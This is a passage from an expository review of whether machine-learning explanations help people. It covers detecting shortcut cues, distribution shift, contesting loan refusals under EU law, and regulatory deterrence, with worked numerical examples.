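| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 |
| Data, score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |

With LIME, the analysts had both the highest accuracy and the largest losses, because accuracy counts every transaction equally, however much money is at stake. In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, explanations appeared to improve accuracy, but half of the purchases were fraudulent, an artificially high share. The later experiment used the real fraud rate of 15 percent, so each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and the explanations always came after the other stages. Its results are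 therefore better evidence that explanations failed to help than that they did harm.

The condition with random features is a useful check because any benefit it produces cannot come from information about the model. Hullman and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on fake hotel reviews with a similar check. Heat maps of the words important to the model raised people's accuracy by 0.10 (interval 0.07 to 0.13), but highlighting random words raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). Much of the benefit may have come from people reading the reviews more carefully.

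Heat maps also seem to add little to a prediction in general. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent when working alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

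### Discovering a misleading cue

The best-known evidence that explanations can expose a shortcut comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They then showed ten new predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

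No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some students might have changed their minds anyway. Snow is also an easy cue to recognize, and the two mistakes suggested that the model was relying on it.

A second experiment in the paper is closer to a real distribution shift. Two models classified online newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism. One was trained on the original messages, including cues such as authors' names, and the other on messages without many of these cues. The first model was right on 94.0 percent of held-out newsgroup messages, compared with 88.6 percent for the second. On web pages about the same topics, the first model's accuracy was only 57.3 percent, below the second's 69.0 percent.

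Online workers saw explanations for up to six documents and had to choose the classifier that would do better in the real world. They did well with every form of explanation tested, whereas choosing by test score would have led to the wrong classifier. In another task, workers removed words that looked irrelevant from the worse classifier's data. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the web pages. The workers had no training in machine learning, but they knew enough about religion to see that an author's name was a bad reason for a prediction.

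Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where nobody has told the developer what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to other images and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They labeled a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85 percent of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10 percent.

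In their user study, 200 people rated dog breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers warned only some of them about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
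| SmoothGrad (a heat map) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (scores for concepts such as "stripes") | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the spurious model only when they had both a warning and TCAV. This conclusion depends on counting a rating of 3 as no rejection. Without a warning, people who had no explanations rated the spurious and normal models equally, but people with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower. An employer that required a 4 before using a model would have rejected the spurious one. This is some evidence for explanations, but it is weak because medians on a five-point scale are coarse.

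The heat maps also highlighted the planted cue when the model did not rely on it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For simple gradient maps of hand X-rays with a hospital tag, the average similarity was 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. On dog photographs the figures were 0.71 and 0.76, so the maps were slightly closer to the ideal when the model did not rely on the cue. The invented explanation in the two-hospital example was useful because it flagged the mark far more often when the model relied on it, which these maps did not do.

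*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful answer, that some explanations may help detect cues the developer doesn't know about. Its measure compares explanations from models that use a cue with explanations from models that don't. A consistent difference would show that the explanations contain information about the cue. But a developer with only one model has no second set to compare, and has to recognize from that model's explanations alone that something is wrong.

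Pooling many explanations can make model errors easier to find. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the stretches of sound that best explained a classifier's decisions. AI models then captioned each stretch, and a language model listed the concepts that kept recurring. In tests with planted cues, the method reliably uncovered what the classifiers had learned, such as using laughter to detect applause, without anyone having to suspect the cue beforehand. But the method only finds cues that the captions can describe, and someone still has to judge whether laughter is a good reason to predict applause.

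### The toxic-comment audit

In the audit by Hullman and colleagues, the task was to flag the language model trained on toxic comments, and the explanations described one to five of the most important sparse autoencoder features.

For an ideal agent, the value of these descriptions rose as features were added, up to three, and then leveled off. With three features, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score was at most about 4 percent of the theoretic value. The grouping problem described earlier applies to these estimates. The measured gains were much smaller.

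| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The fourth and fifth features still helped the auditor, although they gave an ideal agent no new information. Hullman and colleagues take this as a sign that the auditor was not extracting all the available information, and suggest training as a remedy. But this auditor was the language model Qwen3-14B, and people might do better or worse.

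The comparison with no explanation is also flawed because the instructions that came with features told Qwen to act as a security analyst and gave it more guidance. That extra wording could account for some of the gain, but not easily for the rise from 0.00 to 0.04, because the instructions were the same for one feature as for five.

A gain of 0.04 might still be useful, because a real auditor could test the same model with many prompts. If an auditor were right 54 percent of the time on each prompt and made independent mistakes, a majority vote over 101 prompts would be right about 79 percent of the time. More prompts would help much less if the auditor misread the features in the same way each time.

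### What feature scores can fail to show

When a heat map highlights snow, people usually infer that the prediction would change without the snow. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing for inferences like this, about how the model would behave if one feature of the explained case were somewhat different.

Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature would change the output. Sensitivity is the chance that the user correctly says yes, and specificity is the chance that the user correctly says no, each taken over the least favorable model. However the user interprets the scores,

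$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already reaches 1.

The reason is easiest to see in a model $f$ with a single feature. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the average output, so with one feature there is only one score:

$$\phi = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

If the output for this case is 0.8 and the average is 0.5, the score is 0.3. The curve can be either flat or steep near $x$ and still pass through 0.8, and adjusting it far from $x$ can keep the average at 0.5. The score is 0.3 either way, so it can't show whether a small change in $x$ would affect the output much. When a model adds up separate functions of several features, the same argument applies to each function.

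The trick fails for a linear model, which has the same slope everywhere, so its scores do reveal how it responds to changes.

To test whether ordinary models cause the same problem, the researchers retrained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. On tabular data, simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to chance. However, the image tests used questions about single pixels, which may be harder to answer than questions about something as large as a snowy background.

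These results apply most directly to the search for misleading cues, but they also affect recourse, where people want to know which change would alter a decision. They matter too when a doctor rejects a single prediction by reasoning that the model must depend on bone because the map highlights it. They do not rule out tracking average scores over time to see whether the data have changed, since this requires no conclusion about what the model would do with a slightly different case. The theorem also does not cover other kinds of methods, such as sparse autoencoders.

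Shortcuts pose a further problem because the cue and the real feature are correlated in the old data. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves, with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Someone auditing one fixed model can give up stability across retrained versions, but would then have to repeat the audit whenever the developer retrains the model.

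### Noticing that the data have changed

An explanation of one prediction does not directly compare new data with old. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), a separate detector makes that comparison, and the explanation helps a person understand the alert. In one example, a model read an oddly written 5 as a 0, and the detector flagged the image as unusual. The system then retrieved the most similar images from the predicted class and from other classes. The zeros looked quite different from the input, while the nearest images from other classes were 5s that looked much like it. A person could work out the right answer from these images, but the paper presents the example as a case study, not a user test.

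The notes about unusual apartments in the fourth pricing experiment played the same role as the detector. They helped people who might otherwise have missed the odd combination of rooms, but the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual.

A shift can also affect the tool that produces the explanation. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied sparse autoencoders for two language models and divided each autoencoder's error into an unavoidable part and a part that depends on the particular autoencoder. For the smaller model, GPT-2 Small, the autoencoder-dependent part made up about half of the error on familiar text and over 99 percent on text from a new domain. For the larger one, Pythia-1.4B, it was already about 99 percent on familiar text. These shares don't show how much the total error grew, but they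 suggest that much of it is avoidable and that an operator should recheck an autoencoder before relying on it to interpret new data.

### How explanations compare with other tools

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and true states $s$ has two parts:

$$p(x,s)=p(x)\,p(s\mid x)$$

A drift monitor is software that compares incoming data with older data and raises an alert when they differ. The basic form tracks $p(x)$, so it needs no correct answers and can run from the first day. For the third task, this makes it a more direct tool than an explanation. But it can miss a change in $p(s\mid x)$. If criminals learned to make purchases that looked exactly like honest ones, fraud might increase while the transactions looked the same as before. A monitor can also raise an alert about a harmless change, such as brighter images from a new camera.

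A labeled test measures accuracy directly, whatever caused it to change. In the newsgroup example, about 90 labeled web pages would have been enough to pick the better classifier 95 percent of the time, assuming that the two classifiers made independent mistakes. The online workers chose well without any labeled pages. The labels have to come from the new conditions, because more labeled newsgroup messages would only have strengthened the case for the wrong classifier.

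A developer who already suspects a cue can also test for it directly by changing it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted cues. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many trials such a test needs. For one feature, $n$ random changes detect a dependence with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

and never raise a false alarm. Here $\delta$ is how far the feature may move, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that counts, and $L$ limits how steeply the output can change. With $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1$, five trials detect the dependence 92 percent of the time. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90 percent, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. That is affordable for a fast model, but a blind search through every pixel would be hopeless.

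Explanations are therefore most useful for suggesting a cue that the model may be using and nobody suspected, before labels from the new conditions arrive. A developer who finds laughter in the pooled explanations can add laughter to other recordings and check whether the classifier starts to report applause.

### Whether the benchmark or the explanations are at fault

The single-decision benchmark assigns explanations no value for any of these tasks, because its ideal agent already knows how the model performs in the new conditions. The toxic-comment audit corrects this by treating the model as part of the unknown state.

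With that correction, explanations can show a benefit, but most of the measured benefits are still small. In the trial with biased models, clinicians could have avoided the entire 11.3-point loss by recognizing the problem from the heat maps and ignoring the AI. In practice, the heat maps recovered about a fifth of it. In a benchmark that included the model's bias in the state, the heat maps would count as useful information that people mostly failed to use.

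SHAP and Integrated Gradients explanations may not contain the information people need to find a model's flaw. An evaluator can check for this before recruiting participants by training an algorithm to find the flaw from the explanation. If the algorithm can't, the explanation is probably at fault. Chen and colleagues, who used algorithms as stand-ins for study participants, found that when an algorithm did significantly better with one explanation than with another, people did too.

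The evidence so far suggests that the problem lies mostly with the explanations and how people use them. But the benchmark also has a weakness when the task is to find unknown cues, because the evaluator has to list the possible flaws in advance. An agent with such a list is much like the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues warned. The calculation leaves out the value of an explanation that makes someone think of a flaw not on the list.

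## Explanations that let people contest decisions about them

An explanation can go to the person a decision affects, such as someone whose loan application a lender's model has rejected, rather than to the person who makes the decision, such as a doctor reading a heat map. Applicants know their own payment history, but they can't see the lender's record of it or the model. They can appeal, change something and apply again, or give up, and they are the ones who go without the loan if the lender is wrong.

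A refused applicant has only the prediction, so even a perfectly rational applicant could learn something from the explanation. Proposition 1 does not cover this case, because its ideal agent has both the features and the prediction.

### Contesting and recourse

An applicant who contests a loan refusal challenges it as mistaken and asks for a review, while one who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and tries to get a different decision next time, for example by paying off a debt. According to Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, successful recourse should change both the decision and the facts, so that someone who would have defaulted gets a loan and repays it. Successful contesting should change only the decision, because the applicant would have repaid all along.

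| | Recourse | Contesting |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's assumption | The refusal was right | The refusal was wrong |
| Applicant's action | Change their circumstances and reapply | Supply evidence and ask for a review |
| Most useful explanation | A change the applicant can make | A fact that is false, missing or improper to use |
| Relation to the lender | Cooperative | Often adversarial |

The last two rows follow *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026). Huang and Grote point out that one counterfactual rarely serves both purposes. Recourse needs features people can change, such as savings, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns features they can't easily change, such as race or age.

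Seeking recourse and contesting a refusal can both be written as decision problems. Hullman and colleagues' recourse problem leaves out the effort of making the change, although they account for it in a variant where the applicant chooses whether to make that effort. In the contesting problem, the unknown state is whether the refusal was wrong, and the action is whether to appeal.

Someone who confuses the two might save for a year to offset a debt listed on their record by mistake, when a letter to the lender would have been enough.

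### The loan appeal

Suppose a lender has refused 1,000 applicants and was wrong about 100 of them. An appeal costs the applicant 40 in time and fees, a corrected refusal is worth 300, and reviewers correct every wrong refusal that reaches them. Let $w$ be 1 if the refusal was wrong and 0 if it was right. Then

$$u(\text{appeal},w)=300w-40,\qquad u(\text{no appeal},w)=0$$

An appeal is worthwhile only if the chance that the refusal was wrong exceeds $40/300$, or about 13 percent. Applicants who aren't given reasons can only assume the average chance of 10 percent. An appeal would then gain them 30 on average, which is less than the 40 it costs, so nobody appeals.

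Now suppose the lender gives each applicant the main reason for the refusal, such as three missed payments in the past year. Most applicants remember missing them. But 60 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants know that the reason is false, and realize that there must be a false entry in their record. They send in bank statements, and the lender approves their loans. Together they gain

$$60\times(300-40)=15{,}600$$

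or 15.6 per refused applicant. The other 940 still don't appeal. Only 40 of them were wrongly refused, so an appeal would now gain them about 13 on average.

This is information gain in the ordinary sense. If $H$ is what applicants already know and $Z$ is the stated reason, then $R_{H\cup Z}-R_H=15.6-0$. An explanation could achieve at most 26 per applicant, which would require all 100 to learn that the lender was wrong about them.

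The lender also benefits. The stated reason comes from the lender's own records, so it contains nothing new for the lender, but applicants learn from it which of the many facts they know would matter. Their replies, such as the bank statements, then give the lender information that wasn't in its records. A benchmark with one agent misses this benefit because the applicant receives the explanation, while the lender later makes the better decision.

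### When review is costly or unreliable

Suppose each review also costs the lender 50 in staff time, and that 140 of the applicants it was right to refuse have a false entry in their record that did not affect the decision, such as an old address. The table compares three policies, leaving out the lender's profit on the loans it goes on to make.

| What applicants receive | Appeals | Refusals corrected | Gain to applicants | Cost of reviews | Net gain |
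|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of their record | 200 | 60 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| The entry that led to the refusal | 60 | 60 | 15,600 | 3,000 | 12,600 |

Applicants who find a false entry in a copy of their record don't know whether it led to their refusal. It did for 60 of the 200 who find one, and those odds make an appeal worthwhile, so all 200 appeal. Giving applicants the copy therefore uncovers as many wrong refusals as giving them the reason, but giving the reason spares 140 people a pointless appeal.

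Huang and Grote make a similar comparison with the example of Aisha, whose bank denies her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it mentioned that ratio. They conclude that the bank would do better to ask applicants to confirm their records. An evaluator who compared explanations only with giving applicants no information would credit the explanations with a benefit that a copy of the record could mostly provide.

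Unreliable review lowers the value of any explanation. If reviewers corrected only half of the wrong refusals that reached them, the 60 applicants who appealed would gain an average of 110 each instead of 260, for a total of 6,600. If reviewers corrected fewer than 13 percent, nobody would appeal, and even a perfect explanation would be worth nothing to applicants.

Explanations can also leave more mistakes in place. Suppose an appeal cost only 20. Without reasons, all 1,000 applicants would appeal, and the lender would correct all 100 wrong refusals. With reasons, only the 60 would appeal, because the rest would know that their chances were poor. Applicants as a group would be better off by 6,800, but 40 wrong refusals would go uncorrected.

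These figures count only the benefit to the person who appeals, but one correction sometimes helps others too. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a system that recommends brain tumor treatments using a shared set of arguments drawn from clinical guidelines. When a user corrects one of these arguments, the correction applies to every later patient the argument covers. In a case study, contesting a single case substantially improved the system's performance. If a successful loan appeal fixed the same fault for one other applicant, even an unexplained appeal would have an expected benefit of 60, more than its cost of 40. But the person appealing would expect only 30 of that, so they would still not appeal.

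### What makes a refusal wrong

So far, "wrong" has had no exact meaning. Freiesleben and colleagues define it by the decision-maker's own standards, and distinguish three decisions about a person $i$:

$$d^*(i)=y^{(i)},\qquad d(x)=\mathbf{1}[p(x)>\tau],\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\mathbf{1}[\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau]$$

The normatively correct decision, $d^*$, is to approve the applicant if they would repay ($y^{(i)} = 1$) and reject them otherwise. Nobody can know this in advance, so the lender sets a threshold $\tau$ for how likely repayment has to be. The epistemically correct decision, $d$, applies this threshold to the true probability of repayment among people with the applicant's true features, $x$. The actual decision, $\hat d$, applies it to the model's estimate, $\hat p$, based on the features on file, $\tilde x$. Either the estimate or the features may be wrong.

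A refusal can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect even when the lender does everything right. If the lender requires a 70 percent chance of repayment and applicants of a certain kind repay 60 percent of the time, refusing them is epistemically correct, but 60 of every 100 such refusals are normatively incorrect because those applicants would have repaid.

From these definitions the paper derives four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

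| Level | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the truth about this person |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one this person's true features call for |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes an epistemically incorrect decision about someone with similar features, who may be hypothetical |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for someone with similar features |

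If the features on file are right, an error at the second level implies one at the third, and an error at the third implies one at the fourth, but not the other way around. Showing that a model is inaccurate somewhere does little for a particular applicant, because most models are.

### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

In an example Freiesleben and colleagues give from a German credit dataset, a decision tree refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so something is wrong with the model. It was also less accurate (68 percent) than approving everyone would have been (70 percent). But the applicant still can't conclude that the refusal was a mistake.

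The proof for counterfactuals assumes that two nearly identical people deserve the same decision. If the model refuses one and would approve the other, it must be wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual does not show which. In the paper's artificial example, the true probability of repayment equals a single feature $x$ and the correct threshold for approval is 0.5, but the model approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75. It correctly refuses someone at 0.2 but wrongly approves someone at 0.26, since both are below 0.5.

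The argument about LIME relies on the expectation that a feature should push the prediction in a certain direction. In the same example, the probability of repayment rises with $x$, but the model's estimate falls above $x = 0.5$, and LIME would show that fall. At $x = 0.6$ the model estimates 0.8 when the true probability is 0.6. Both figures are above the threshold, so the decision is still right, as is every other decision within 0.1 of that point.

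The third method, Anchors, finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar cases. Here it could report that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. A person who knows that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan can tell that some of these approvals are wrong. The paper's counterexample is someone at 0.55, whom the model correctly approves.

This last result is less general than it looks, because the human rule does not cover the person at 0.55. If a correct rule, such as "anyone with this much in savings should get the loan", did cover a refused applicant, the rule alone would prove the refusal wrong, and the applicant would not need an explanation.

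An applicant can also get more out of a counterfactual than the theorem suggests. The counterfactual describes a similar person whom the lender would approve. If the two deserve the same decision, a lender that defends this approval has to concede that it was wrong to refuse the applicant. The lender can avoid this concession by admitting that the approval would be the mistake, or by arguing that the difference between the two people matters. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two applicants aged 17 and 18, where only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan.

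### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think do warrant reversal. The first is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and other choices would have produced other models with much the same accuracy. Suppose that 30 of 100 such models approve an applicant and 70 refuse. If approval is correct, 70 of them are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant:

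$$P(\hat d\neq d)\;\ge\;\min\{P(\hat d=1),\,P(\hat d=0)\}$$

This is better evidence for a review than for a reversal. The bound can never exceed one half, and it averages over models that the lender might have picked. It does not give the probability that the refusal is wrong. In the example, the refusal could be correct given the applicant's features, and the 30 models that gave a different result would then be wrong.

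The second kind is an incorrect feature value, like the false entries in the loan example. If the model decides correctly given accurate data, and correcting the data changes its decision, then the original decision was epistemically incorrect. A lender could reject this argument only by questioning its own model. To make this argument, applicants need to see their data and find out what the model would have decided with the correction. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting applicants test a limited number of alternative inputs.

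The third kind is overruling evidence, meaning facts that the model never considered. A student flagged by a cheating detector might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. Their proof counts false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which is appropriate only for a decision threshold of 0.5.

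A lender with a higher threshold can make more mistakes when it has more evidence. Suppose it gains 1 from each loan that is repaid and loses 4 on each default, so it should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.8. It approves 100 applicants who each have a chance of 0.85, and 15 of them default. New evidence then shows that half of them have a chance of 0.95 and half a chance of 0.75. The lender now refuses the second half, and on average it makes 40 wrong decisions instead of 15, mostly by refusing people who would have repaid. Yet its average gain per applicant rises from 0.25 to 0.375. By Blackwell's theorem, more evidence can never reduce an ideal lender's expected utility. That still gives the lender a reason to consider the student's drafts or their equivalent, but it does not guarantee applicants fewer mistakes.

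None of the three is an explanation of the usual kind, which is why the paper concludes that explanations are not enough. That conclusion is compatible with the loan example. The stated reason led 60 people to an incorrect feature value, but they needed their bank statements to prove that the refusals were wrong.

How much an explanation has to prove also depends on its purpose. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and use the lower standard in their definition of contestability. A nearby error could meet the lower standard. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) also notes a gap between the two standards. According to the paper, counterfactuals are unlikely to be enough to contest a decision in court, and nobody has settled whether an explanation that helps someone decide to appeal is also sufficient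 for the review.

### Getting the right explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections, such as discrimination, for which explanations may be more useful. If changing only an applicant's race would have changed the decision, the applicant has grounds for complaint, whether or not they would have repaid the loan.

Even then, the counterfactual may be only part of the case a person has to make. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejection for low-skill service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. Knowing that a better test score would have won him an interview would have helped him. But he also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that the illness did not affect his work. His past job reports supported the claim about his work, but another applicant with the same score might have had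 no such reports.

The larger difficulty is that many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. A rejected applicant might have received an interview if they had one more year of experience, or if they were of a different race. Methods designed for recourse usually report the smallest change, which here could be the extra year rather than race. An employer that wants to avoid complaints could also report whichever counterfactual seems most harmless, a practice that Huang and Grote, following earlier work, call "explanation hacking."

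Checking every possibility quickly becomes a lot of work. A model might reject a woman of color it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a man of color. Testing race and gender separately would miss this. With $k$ features the employer should not use, there are $2^k-1$ combinations to check, even if each feature has only one alternative value. This is 3 combinations for two features and 1,023 for ten.

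Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask their own questions, up to a limit, with help from a case worker. One of their examples shows why the help matters. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but it would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Linking his diet to fatigue is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the link doesn't apply to him. To contest the prediction, he has to know how diet affects iron, how iron affects fatigue, and how his own condition changes the picture.

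The limit on questions protects confidential details about the model and other people's data, since enough answers can let an outsider reconstruct a model. It also makes someone with a valid complaint more likely to run out of questions before they can show that it is valid. The cost of case workers should be counted along with the cost of reviews. Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is acceptable.

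### Rights to an explanation in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, addresses explanations and appeals in separate articles. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 22 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When such a decision is allowed, people generally have the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

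The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted both articles in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do in practice.

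The judgment of February 27, 2025, as quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz notizen, requires a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, according to a summary by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that considers some of this information a trade secret must inform an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides, rather than simply withhold it.

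This matches the loan example closely, because people who know which data the lender used can notice that an entry is false. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, stresses that the court tied the explanation to the right to contest. It also cites a related case, about a person whom the authorities had barred from a public demonstration, in which the court held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. The applicants face the same choice when they decide whether to appeal.

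The judgment does not clearly extend to the other kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues want. They argue that the GDPR could be read more broadly, so that the right to express a point of view would cover submitting new evidence, and the right to an explanation would cover testing alternative inputs and learning how much equally good models disagree. They acknowledge that this interpretation would place heavy demands on companies.

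The EU's AI Act adds another right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which is limited to fully automated decisions, it can apply when an employee makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not itself include a right to contest the decision. BEUC proposes that people use the explanation to decide whether to complain to a market surveillance authority, as Article 85 allows.

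The start date is not entirely clear, but by the wording of the amended Act, the right in Article 86 is already in force. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as August 2, 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the amending regulation on EUR-Lex left Article 86 unchanged. The amended Article 113 keeps August 2, 2026 as the general start date, and its exceptions do not include Article 86.

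However, the amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover any system yet. Many existing systems may remain exempt after that date, because the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already in use before then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, though, must comply by August 2, 2030.

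### Evidence on fairness and appeals

Most of the research on this question concerns whether decisions seem fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people judged both human and machine decisions to be fairer when they received clear, individual reasons. The reasons also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between the two. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), summarizing research on procedural justice, reports that people also see a process as fairer when they have a legitimate way to contest the result, and when someone other than the original decision-maker hears the appeal.

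These findings do not show that explanations help people correct mistakes, and may even suggest the opposite. According to *Fair and Responsible AI*, how fair a process seems can affect whether people accept a decision or contest it. A plausible reason might therefore persuade some wrongly refused applicants to give up. If 20 of the 60 in the loan example gave up because they trusted the lender's record over their own memory, the gain would fall from 15,600 to 10,400, even as applicants rated the process as fairer.

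*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) also measured perceptions, in two online studies where UK adults judged the justice of algorithmic decisions explained in different styles. Each participant saw only one style in the first study and several in the second, because the researchers suspected that comparing styles might affect the ratings. Neither study asked participants to decide whether to appeal a real decision about themselves.

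Measuring the value of explanations for appeals would take a different experiment. A lender could randomly assign refused applicants to receive no reasons, a copy of their record, or the entry that led to the refusal, then count the appeals and the refusals it corrected. It would also have to review the refusals of a random sample of people who did not appeal. The success rate of appeals alone could be misleading. In the example where an appeal costs 20, giving reasons raises the success rate from 10 to 100 percent, but the number of corrected refusals falls from 100 to 60.

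## Explanations that hold decision-makers to account

An appeal can correct one refused applicant's decision, but a regulator can change how the lender treats every applicant by approving its model, forbidding it, or fining the lender for using it. The lender is accountable because it has to justify its conduct to a regulator that can impose these consequences. A hospital board oversees its doctors in the same way. Economists call the overseer the principal and the decision-maker the agent, and study what happens when their aims partly differ. For example, a lender and its regulator both want borrowers to repay, but the regulator may also care about discrimination or about losses in a recession.

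An explanation can help a regulator in two ways. First, it can reveal something about the model before the regulator decides whether to approve it. This is ordinary information gain, with the model as the unknown state, as in the toxic-comment audit. Second, a lender that expects to have to explain its model may build a different one from the start.

### Deterring a harmful model

Suppose a lender could use a model that earns it an extra 5 per loan and harms borrowers by 20. By law, auditors check 20 percent of loans, and the lender pays 40 for each loan on which they find misuse. An audit detects misuse 30 percent of the time without explanations and 90 percent of the time with them. The expected penalty per loan is

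$$0.2\times0.3\times40=2.4\ \text{ without explanations, and }\ 0.2\times0.9\times40=7.2\ \text{ with them}$$

Misuse earns the lender 5, so it is profitable without explanations but loses money with them. Once the regulator requires explanations, the misuse stops. Borrowers gain 20 and the lender loses 5, for a net social gain of 15 per loan. The penalty isn't included because it only transfers money between parties.

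Better detection doesn't always deter misuse. The lender stops only if audits detect misuse more than $5/(0.2\times40)=62.5$ percent of the time, so an explanation that doubled detection from 30 to 60 percent would not change the lender's conduct. False alarms weaken deterrence because they add an expected penalty for honesty. If audits detect misuse with probability $q$ and wrongly penalize honest loans with probability $r$, misuse stops only if $q-r>0.625$. If an explanation method did no better than guessing, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved can happen with SHAP, $q$ and $r$ would be equal and the audits would not deter misuse.

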